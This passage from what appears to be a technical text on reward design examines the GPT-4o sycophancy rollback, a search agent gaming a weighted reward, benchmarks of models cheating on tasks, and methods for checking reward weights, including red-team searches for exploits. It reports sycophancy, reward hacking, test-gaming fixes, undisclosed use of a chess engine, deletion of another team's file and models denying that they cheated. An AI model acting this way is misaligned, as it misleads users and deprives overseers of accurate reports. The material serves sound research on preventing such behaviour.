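Researchers can write down the true reward in a simulation, but a company training a chatbot can't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began restoring the previous version on April 28.

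An OpenAI update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable replies.

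This can happen without anyone lowering the weight on the primary signal. Suppose that signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, any weight above 0.6 on the ratings makes the flattering reply score higher overall. The two signals may agree on most other prompts, so the ratings can look useful on average. Small changes can also add up. If three changes each move the balance toward flattery by 0.12, the honest reply would still score higher when the company tested each change separately, but not when it combined them.

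The numbers in this example are invented, because OpenAI didn't disclose its weights. The company called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the new reward. The case is good evidence that a model trained on several rewards became sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the balance between those rewards caused this.

The update generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behavior, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

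The user trial was not fully independent of the reward. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just trained the model on ratings of the same kind. A model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well on both the reward and the trial. The trial was therefore not really a held-out measure of sycophancy, and the testers' vague unease may have been the best evidence available. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when user trials look good.

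### A search agent's score and its accuracy

Verma's search agent, whose failures with per-part normalization came up earlier, had already failed with an ordinary weighted sum. The agent is a language model with 4 billion parameters that answers questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia text. A reward for correct answers alone had led it to answer from memory when it should have searched, so Verma added four terms for good conduct:

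R = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit when an answer overlaps the correct one. Grounding measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages. The three penalties are for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

| Training step | Training score | Exact-match accuracy | What else happened |
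|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding was improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding reached about 88%, with about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Answers grew until they hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Verma had doubled the length limit |

Exact-match accuracy, the share of held-out questions for which the final answer matches the reference answer, fell by about seven points while the training score looked good. The agent made about one search per question, which suggests almost the opposite of Verma's description of it as searching a lot to look diligent. It may have learned to search once, which kept the penalties low, and build its answer from whatever words came back. Accuracy would then fall most on questions that need two facts from two searches.

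### Whether the sum or the weights were at fault

Verma argues that no choice of weights would have fixed this reward. In a sum, the agent can earn the points for good conduct whether or not its answer is right, so new weights would only change which shortcut it takes. The repair was to multiply those points by a gate that depends on correctness:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (conduct terms)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3 and 0.73 for a fully correct one. In the examples below, good conduct is worth 0.4 points before the gate:

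| Answer | F1 | Conduct | Sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, well conducted | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Partly right, no credit for conduct | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Right, no credit for conduct | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, well conducted | 1 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

The sum ranks the wrong answer above the partly right one, and the gate reverses that order. A smooth gate also gives a nearly correct answer some credit for conduct, which a strict right-or-wrong gate wouldn't.

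Lower weights would do more than relocate the problem, so the claim about weights is too strong. If the conduct terms can change the total reward by at most b, then by the earlier argument about small errors in a reward, the policy with the highest total has an average F1 at most b below the best achievable. Limiting the conduct terms to a range of 0.02 would therefore limit the loss to two points of F1, at least for a model that fully optimizes the reward. The drawback is that lower weights would also make the conduct terms less effective.

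Weights still matter after the gate is in place. Consider an example in which each answer is simply right or wrong, and accuracy falls from 26.8% to 19.9% while conduct improves from 0 to B. Under the sum, this change raises the reward if B is above 0.07. Under the gate, the new average is 0.199 × (1 + 0.73 × B), which exceeds 0.268 only if B is above about 0.47. Conduct must therefore improve about seven times as much under the gate to offset the lost accuracy, but a designer who gives conduct a large enough weight could still cause the change to raise the reward. Also, if penalties on a correct answer total more than about 1.37, it scores below zero, and a wrong answer, which scores zero, would do better.

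Verma's ablations, experiments that remove or change one piece of the design, support the gate only moderately. The version without the gate got worse but didn't collapse, so Verma concludes that the gate improves learning but isn't needed to prevent collapse. A version trained on F1 alone, which amounts to setting every conduct weight to zero, searched far too often and collapsed by about step 600. A version with a constant gate did worst. If "constant" means that conduct counts equally for right and wrong answers, this was another weighted sum with different weights, and its poor result suggests that weights matter. Checking the claim directly would require testing the sum with moderately lower conduct weights, which none of these three versions clearly did.

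The attempts to remove one conduct term at a time were mostly unfinished. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the one without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the one without the redundancy penalty hadn't started.

The measurements are also noisy. Two evaluations of the best later version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. The unexplained 7.7-point gap is larger than the fall that first revealed the problem, although the later collapses leave little doubt that something was wrong. By Verma's own formula, it takes about 16 training runs of each version to establish a five-point difference between two versions, and the ablations appear to be single runs.

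The finished agent's results also don't show whether the gated reward helped. Verma credits it for scores of 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on NQ, two sets of factual questions, but the book gives the same two figures for an earlier run that changed something else, improving the description of the search tool. The gate is a sensible design and fits Liu and colleagues' finding that making one reward conditional on another can work better than adjusting weights, but the evidence here comes from one small agent.

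### Cheating rates in late 2026

Current models still cheat, at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and four models with public weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1%. These figures are imprecise, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

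Gray Swan tests finished models on set tasks and counts what they do, whatever rewards their developers used, so the rates don't measure misweighting. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Training might have encouraged this by giving side effects too little weight, leaving them out or checking only whether the space was free. The model might also have misunderstood what it was allowed to delete.

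A low rate of test tampering on this benchmark also does not show that a model's reward weights were right. A developer can train a model specifically not to tamper with tests while still rewarding it too much for brevity or agreeableness, so a sycophantic model could do well.

Results also depend heavily on the tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

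### Cheating or misunderstanding

Some apparent cheating may come from a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction. In the LessWrong forum post *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program after being told that this is a test of its "ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine to choose its moves in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could plausibly count them as part of its ability.

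Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" in the prompt reduced engine use to 1 game in 10. The new prompt still didn't forbid the engine, and only a win earned any points. The model played the other nine games without the engine and lost them all, so it followed the clearer instruction even though it earned no points that way. This is hard to explain if the model simply pursued the highest stated reward.

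Hoang found this wording by trying 41 versions of the prompt three times each, then testing the five most promising in ten new games each. The new games guard against picking a version that had only been lucky, but the search shows only that some clear wordings work. Another of the five, which defined ability as "your own knowledge", still led to engine use in 3 of 10 games. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that users need to know in advance that a request will work as intended, and can't try every phrasing first.

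Explicit rules don't always stop models from cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 attempts checked individually. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and stricter instructions made four models cheat more. Ambiguous instructions may therefore explain much of the cheating in such tests, but not all of it.

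The objection is weaker for the training cases. Pan and colleagues' agents received only a reward, with no written instructions to misread, and the researchers had defined the true objective in advance. OpenAI had already published guidelines discouraging sycophancy in its models before the GPT-4o update.

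## Checking the weights before training

A reward needs two kinds of check. Some of its parts estimate probabilities, such as a grading model's confidence that an answer is correct, and a designer can test these against results, as economists test odds. The weights are value judgments, such as how much a crash should count, and results can't show whether they are right. The designer has to work out what the weights imply and ask whether people agree with those implications.

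### Testing scores like prices

The simplest test of a probability is a reliability plot. To make one for Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues grouped contracts by price, from 1 to 99 cents, and plotted the share of each group that won. If prices are accurate, the points lie close to the diagonal, with 30-cent contracts winning about 30% of the time. Kalshi's points tended to fall below the diagonal at low prices and above it at high ones.

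They also ran a regression, which reduces the plot to two numbers:

outcome − price = α + ψ × price + error

The outcome is 100 cents if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If prices are right on average at every level, the constant α and the slope ψ are both zero. For 156,986 prices of "yes" contracts, the constant was −1.736 cents and the slope was 0.034. At a price of 5 cents, the implied error is −1.736 + 0.034 × 5, or −1.57 cents. The contract is therefore worth about 3.4 cents. At 95 cents, the error is +1.49 cents and the contract is worth about 96.5 cents.

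The slope and the constant should be tested together. For contracts on politics, the slope was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the constant was clearly negative, at −1.9 cents. For entertainment, the constant was −2.8 and the slope 0.020, so the fitted line stays below zero and "Yes" contracts were too expensive at every price. This is a different fault from the favorite-longshot bias.

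The regression can also miss an error that the plot reveals. Suppose a grader scores a third of its answers 0.1, a third 0.5 and a third 0.9, and 15%, 40% and 95% of them, respectively, are correct. The errors are +5, −10 and +5 points. They average zero and have no trend, so both coefficients are zero, although the grader overrates the middle group by 10 points.

The same test should work on a grader if human verdicts replace outcomes, though this is an inference from the market studies. The designer would have people mark a sample of answers right or wrong, then regress the verdict minus the score on the score. Since grouping can change a measured bias, as it did on Polymarket, the designer should repeat the test for each type of task and each range of scores. A grader that overrates code and underrates essays could look accurate overall. These separate tests need a lot of data, since detecting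 an error of 1.5 percentage points among answers scored around 0.95 takes about 840 independent verdicts on such answers.

Verdicts often aren't independent. Bürgi and colleagues adjusted their standard errors because a contract's prices on successive days share one outcome and only one candidate can win an election. Similarly, several answers to one prompt tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, then 1,000 verdicts on ten answers to each of 100 prompts give an estimate of the average error about as precise as 180 independent verdicts would.

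To check a reward model trained on human preferences, the designer first has to convert differences in score into probabilities. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, if one answer scores d points more than another, the chance that people prefer it is 1/(1 + exp(−d)). A lead of one point implies 73%, so the designer can check whether people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.

Human verdicts are also less reliable than race results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write and revise rewards for simulated robots. Two of the researchers watched video clips and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on simple tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 on patient-care tasks. Part of the reason is that people can only judge reliably what they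 can see or measure, and video doesn't show force. One robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

### Crash rates in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues judged reward weights by working out what they implied about crashes. They examined ten of the 19 driving publications in their review in depth, and nine of these gave enough information to score three outcomes: a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space.

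Seven of the nine rewards scored a trip that was certain to end in a crash above leaving the car parked, though almost anyone would prefer to leave it parked. Knox and colleagues report that one of these rewards gave 1 point per meter of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Under that reward, a one-kilometer trip that ends in a crash halfway scores about 501 points, compared with zero for staying parked.

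Another reward, which looks much more sensible, gives 100 points for arriving and −50 for a crash, but also penalizes the car for driving below its target speed. Staying parked until the six-minute time limit scores −3,711, while the trip with the crash scores +175. A designer can't see this ranking by looking only at the crash penalty.

For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even probability, which depends here on the score for staying parked:

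break-even chance of success = (parked − crash) / (finished − crash)

The stricter of the two rewards gives about −2,342 for a crash, −120 for staying parked and −31 for finishing, so driving scores the same on average as staying parked when the chance of success is 96.2%. (The paper's appendix prints the crash score as −515.71, which leaves out the penalty for speed, but its final result includes that penalty.) At that success rate, the car crashes on about 1 trip in 26, which is once every 1.02 kilometers because the trips were only 40 meters long. Under the other reward, the two choices score the same at one crash every 0.11 kilometers.

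Knox and colleagues estimate that a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable even under the stricter reward. The estimate is rough, though a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. The researchers multiplied that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to allow for alcohol, and they had to assume speeds and trip lengths for several papers. One of the nine rewards was also for a racing video game.

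One defense of low crash penalties is that an agent penalized too heavily for crashing early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its true value as the agent's driving improves.

The crash comparisons are two of eight proposed checks. Failing any of checks 1 to 4 shows that the reward is faulty, while failing any of the others is a warning.

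| Check | Question | In the driving publications |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | Yes in 13 of 19, and arguably in 2 more |
| 2. Preferences | Does it rank clear cases as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk | Is the break-even crash rate acceptable? | Not in any of the 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Does a trained system misbehave in a way the reward encourages? | No blatant cases, but one racing car kept to the center of the track when it shouldn't have |
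| 5. Missing parts | Does the reward leave out something people care about? | Example: passenger comfort |
| 6. Double counting | Do two parts measure the same result? | Example: a collision penalty and a repair bill |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the system behaved well? | Yes for all 8 whose authors described the process |
| 8. Description | Did the authors write down the reward, discounting, time step and ending conditions? | Only 1 of 10 did so fully |

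Check 4 needs a trained system. The others need only the formula, its history and some arithmetic.

Some of these checks reveal a fault that no weight can fix. Suppose a reward is proportional to the share of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second car, but changing the weight on progress changes both scores equally.

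### Asking people to rank outcomes

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the preference check to many pairs of outcomes. People say which outcome in each pair is better, and the designer checks which one has the higher total reward. If there are no ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

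It is 1 if the reward always agrees with people and −1 if it never does.

Their example is a driving reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a risky trip with a 10% chance of crashing, which is worth 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). Under this reward, the risky trip ranks above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of outcomes, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

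A high coefficient can be misleading, though. Those other five pairs would agree for any positive reward for finishing and any penalty for crashing, so 0.67 is the lowest coefficient this list can produce. If the designer raises the penalty from 50 to 91, the risky trip is worth −0.1 and the coefficient becomes 1, even though driving still earns a positive reward on average when almost 1 trip in 10 ends in a crash. Only pairs that involve a trade-off test the weights, and some of those trade-offs need to be close to the limit of what people would accept.

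In Muslimani and colleagues' first experiment, 11 practitioners chose between rewards for a small grid game. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 93% when they also saw the coefficients. Coefficients based on 12 recorded runs of the game closely matched those based on 1,200. But the "expert" ranking came from the game's own performance measure, so it lacked the inconsistency of human judgments.

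In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used real judgments and a harder task. Another group of 11 practitioners adjusted eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them could see the total reward for each landing in a pair, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six people's weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was also slow, averaging 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without.

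A dozen examples may be too few for a complicated task. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which covers a realistic racing game, found that the coefficient predicted which trained agents would win later comparisons only when the set of preferences was large enough. Its main experiments collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

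The list should also include bad behavior that might score well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that, in the robot benchmark, simple scripts could earn high rewards meant for walking and crawling by making a humanoid hop backward or rock in place. A designer can write and score scripts like these without training anything.

### Distances between rewards

Another approach compares two reward functions directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that requires no training. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), EPIC first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping, then measures how well they correlate. It therefore ignores differences that don't affect the best policy, such as every weight being ten times larger.

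A designer who had the correct reward to compare with wouldn't need the check. EPIC can still compare two drafts, but they may differ in an important way even when the distance between them is small. Suppose two rewards both give 10 for finishing and 0 for staying parked, but one gives −50 for a crash and the other −999,990. Driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked if fewer than 1 in 6 trips end in a crash under the first reward, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 under the second. If the three outcomes count equally, the rewards have a correlation of 0.99 and a distance of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

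*STARC* (2023) proves a more general limitation of EPIC. EPIC bounds how much true reward a system could lose, but the bound depends on the overall size of the numbers in the reward function. A loss that is small compared with those numbers could still be most of what the system could have gained.

### How experts overfit their rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 surveyed practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A reward designed this way can overfit, meaning that it works with the algorithm and settings used to tune it but not with others.

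Booth and colleagues studied this with a grid game that has food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while thirsty. A reward for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the real goal. Then they changed either the learning rate or the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and ranked the rewards again. The correlations between rankings were 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward's success under one setting barely predicted its success under another.

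They also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards made the right policy optimal. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. With the same algorithm, one person's discarded reward produced a total of 138,092 steps without hunger during training, while the submitted one produced 1,031.

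The most common mistake was to rate each state separately. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking looks reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water, drink forever and never eat, which earns 0.3 on most steps. Ranking complete runs would expose the mistake, because a person would see that the agent stays hungry for the whole game.

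The results come from one simple game in which the researchers knew the real goal. Trial and error may do more harm or less when the designer is still working out the goal. Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward after watching a trained system if its behavior has changed the designer's understanding of the task.

### Treating the weights as evidence

A designer usually chooses weights with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes treating the written weights as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, rather than as a definition of the goal everywhere.

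*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that should reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. Any weight on lava produces the same behavior on those maps, so the tests provide no evidence about the intended weight. A robot that takes the written reward literally may later drive through lava because the reward doesn't penalize it.

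The method first assumes that designers tend to write weights that work well in their tests. If w is a possible set of intended weights, the probability of the designer writing a given reward is proportional to

exp(β × average value, under w, of the behavior it produces in the tests)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give the probability of each w, given the reward that the designer wrote. Finally, in a new situation, the robot considers a sample of likely weightings and takes the route with the best worst-case score. Since some of them penalize lava heavily, it goes around.

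Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps with 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided lava in simple versions, and largely avoided it even with only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The method did worse when the written reward used a classifier's terrain labels instead of the raw readings. The labels aren't a linear function of the readings, which made it harder to find weights that matched the robot's behavior in the tests.

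Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method can't recover the right reward unless that reward is among the weightings it considers, and it assumes that designers' errors aren't systematic. Booth and colleagues' experiment supports the basic idea, since many of its rewards worked only in the easier layouts. But the participants shared a habit of rating states one at a time, a systematic error that the method doesn't account for.

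A designer can use the same idea without building it into a robot, by collecting the weightings that fit the test cases and looking for new cases where those weightings lead to different behavior. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) automates the search. In experiments with simulated designers, the environments it chose led to better rewards than random or difficult-looking ones. One useful case, a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, looked easy but led the car to crash. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and infers which true rewards are likely given all of them.

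### One reward through all the checks

The chatbot reward from earlier has weights of 0.6 for correctness, 0.1 for length and 0.3 for politeness. Suppose the correctness score is now a grader's estimate of the chance that an answer is right. All the results below are invented.

The designer first checks the grader by having people mark a sample of the answers it scored. They find that 75% of the answers scored 0.9 are right, as are 45% of those scored 0.5. A regression of the real chance minus the score on the score has a constant of 0.075 and a slope of −0.25, so the real chance that an answer is right is 0.075 + 0.75 × score. Two answers whose real chances differ by 30 percentage points therefore get scores 40 points apart, and a written weight of 0.6 on the score acts like a weight of 0.8 on the real chance. Replacing each score with the corrected chance brings the effective weight back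 to 0.6.

The next step is to check the value weights. Being short and gracious instead of long and curt adds 0.4 to the reward, as much as a 67-percentage-point increase in the chance of being right. Few designers would accept that trade if they saw it stated this way.

To find out what people would accept, the designer shows them three pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is short and gracious, and the other is long and curt but more likely to be right. The difference in likelihood is 60 percentage points in the first pair, 30 in the second and 5 in the third. The reward is higher for the gracious answer in all three. People choose the curt answer in the first two pairs and the gracious one in the third, so the reward matches their choice once and differs twice, which gives a coefficient of (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Adding pairs in which one answer is better in every way would raise the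 coefficient without improving the reward.

The designer then keeps every weighting that fits these choices. In all of them, being short and gracious is worth between 5 and 30 points of correctness. Some of these weightings favor different answers when the gap in correctness is 15 points, so the designer asks people to judge a pair with that gap. If they choose the curt answer again, the range narrows to between 5 and 15. Keeping the weight on correctness at 0.6 and cutting length to 0.02 and politeness to 0.04 makes being short and gracious worth 10 points, which is within that range.

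Weights of 0.06 for length and zero for politeness would fit all these choices equally well, because length and politeness changed together in every pair. The two sets of weights give different results when comparing a short, curt answer with a long, gracious one that is equally likely to be right, so the designer should show people that pair next.

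## Testing the reward with an optimizer before deployment

The checks so far compare outcomes that someone thought of in advance, but an optimizer can find outputs that nobody considered. A designer should therefore also run a search for high-reward outputs before the real system does. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding in the resources they require. All of them need a held-out measure of quality, such as human judgments not used in the reward.

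Verma recommends writing a few good, bad and nearly right outputs by hand and scoring them with the reward before any training, because a bug in the reward and a failure to learn look exactly the same on the training curve.

### Choosing the best of n outputs

Best-of-n sampling requires no training. A model writes n outputs for each prompt, and the designer keeps the one with the highest reward. The designer repeats this with larger values of n, each time scoring the kept outputs on a held-out measure of quality. Their average reward can only rise with n, so the reward fails the test if the held-out score falls.

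Suppose 40% of a chatbot's answers are like the right but curt answer from the first section, 10% are like the wrong but gracious one, and the other 50% are wrong, long and curt. The two sets of weights considered there, for correctness, length and politeness, give these results:

| n | Distance from the original model | Right answers with weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Right answers with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
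|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 87% | 59% |
| 16 | 1.8 | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 64 | 3.2 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

With the second set of weights, the gracious answer scores highest whenever it appears. Accuracy still rises at first, because a group of four often contains a right answer and no gracious one. A designer who tested only up to n = 4 would have approved the faulty weights.

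The distance is the KL divergence from the original model, the quantity that a KL penalty limits. For best-of-n it is

log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be an output's percentile when the model's outputs are ranked by reward. Best-of-n makes that output n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because it can be any of the n draws and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the formula above. Wahi notes that the formula is an upper bound. Ties reduce the distance, and in the chatbot example the true value at n = 64 with the second set of weights is about 2.3.

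Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran this kind of test on a language model with 3 billion parameters, using a reward model to choose among its answers. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose among 512 answers. On BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

The n at which quality starts to fall depends on how widely the rewards vary. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider right answers that score higher on average and wrong answers whose scores vary more. If both follow normal distributions, best-of-n helps at first but eventually chooses almost only wrong answers, because the more variable scores supply the extremes. The turning point is roughly

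n* = exp(G² / (2 × S²))

where G is the gap between the average scores and S is the difference between the standard deviations. If G is 1 and S is 0.5, n* is about 7. If S is only 0.25, n* is about 3,000, and a test that stopped at n = 64 would miss the decline.

As n grows, the quality of the answer that best-of-n picks can also change direction more than once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that quality must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the proxy reward and those in the top 0.2%. Best-of-n then picks a good answer 15% of the time at n = 1, 51% at n = 8, 16% at n = 64 and 86% at n = 1,000. The result does hold if true quality changes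 direction at most once as the proxy reward rises.

A reward that passes a best-of-n test can still fail in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does to reach the same reward, so equal distances don't mean equal optimization. Best-of-n also selects only from what the model already writes. If an exploit appears once in 10,000 outputs, a group of 64 will contain it only about 0.6% of the time, whereas training can make it more common with every step.

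### Raising and lowering each weight

A designer who stores each sampled output's score on every part of the reward can repeat the best-of-n test under new weights with almost no extra computation, because only the weighted sum changes. In the chatbot example, with the weights on length and politeness fixed at 0.2 and 0.4 and a weight of w on correctness, the right answer earns w + 0.08 and the gracious one earns 0.6. The choice therefore switches at w = 0.52. At n = 64, the chatbot is right 0.1% of the time if w is 0.51 and almost always if w is 0.53.

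The designer should check whether any such jump falls inside the range of weights that people's choices support, found as in the previous section. If one does, those choices aren't precise enough to set the weight safely.

Yu and colleagues varied a weight in this way. They mixed the reward model's score with a penalty for unusual outputs, which the reward model is more likely to misjudge:

| Weight on the penalty | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
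|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 (penalty only) | 81.3% | 79.8% |

The results for different weights differ by about 3 points at each weight's best n, but by about 10 points at n = 512. Tests under weak optimization can therefore make a weight look much less important than it will be under strong optimization.

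### Reading the highest-reward outputs

The outputs with the highest rewards are a good place to look for errors in a reward. Bookmakers similarly study customers who regularly beat the odds, because those customers' bets show where the odds are wrong.

If an exploit appears once in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of containing it. If the designer instead draws 64 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and reads the highest-scoring one for each prompt, about six of the 1,000 outputs read will use the exploit, as long as it outscores everything else.

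People should judge the outputs with the highest total reward mixed with random outputs for the same prompts, without seeing the rewards. The reward fails if the high-reward outputs are no better than the random ones, or if many high-reward outputs share a feature nobody wanted. This check can miss good outputs that earn too little reward, so the designer should also read some low-reward outputs that do well on the held-out measure.

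Verma logs the full text of each output, along with its score on each part of the reward, whether it was correct, whether it hit the length limit and which version of the reward code scored it. The designer can use these logs to rescore old outputs after changing the reward. Verma also labels the cause of each wrong answer, since different causes need different repairs. On one set of questions, the search agent usually found the right evidence but extracted the answer imprecisely, while on another it failed to find the evidence at all.

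The range of exploits the review covers also matters. In a small simulated experiment, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that training produced fewer exploits when audits covered a larger share of exploit types from the start.

### Directed search

A designer can also ask people or models to attack the reward by looking for exploits, which are outputs with high reward and low quality. The attackers get the task and sometimes the code that computes the reward. The designer counts the tasks for which they find an exploit, and treats every confirmed exploit as a failure of the reward.

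In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks scored by an automatic checker. The models couldn't see the checker's code, but they found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) gave models 49 software bugs and asked for wrong fixes that would still pass the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 managed this for 22.4% of the bugs, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an average of 57.8%. One wrong fix set encryption options only for the exact file names that appeared in the test. Three runs of the newer model cost about $10.

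An output that passes the tests may be a correct fix rather than an exploit. When Rajan didn't show the attacker the correct fix, 31% of the supposed exploits that passed were that fix. Rajan therefore ran each one alongside the correct fix and counted it as an exploit only if the two behaved differently.

These audits looked for loopholes in automatic checkers, not for bad weights. It seems reasonable to test weights the same way, by asking the attacker for outputs that earn a high total reward but do badly on the part that matters most. For the chatbot, the attacker would write the most pleasing wrong answer it could. If that answer earned more reward than an ordinary right one, the weights would fail the test.

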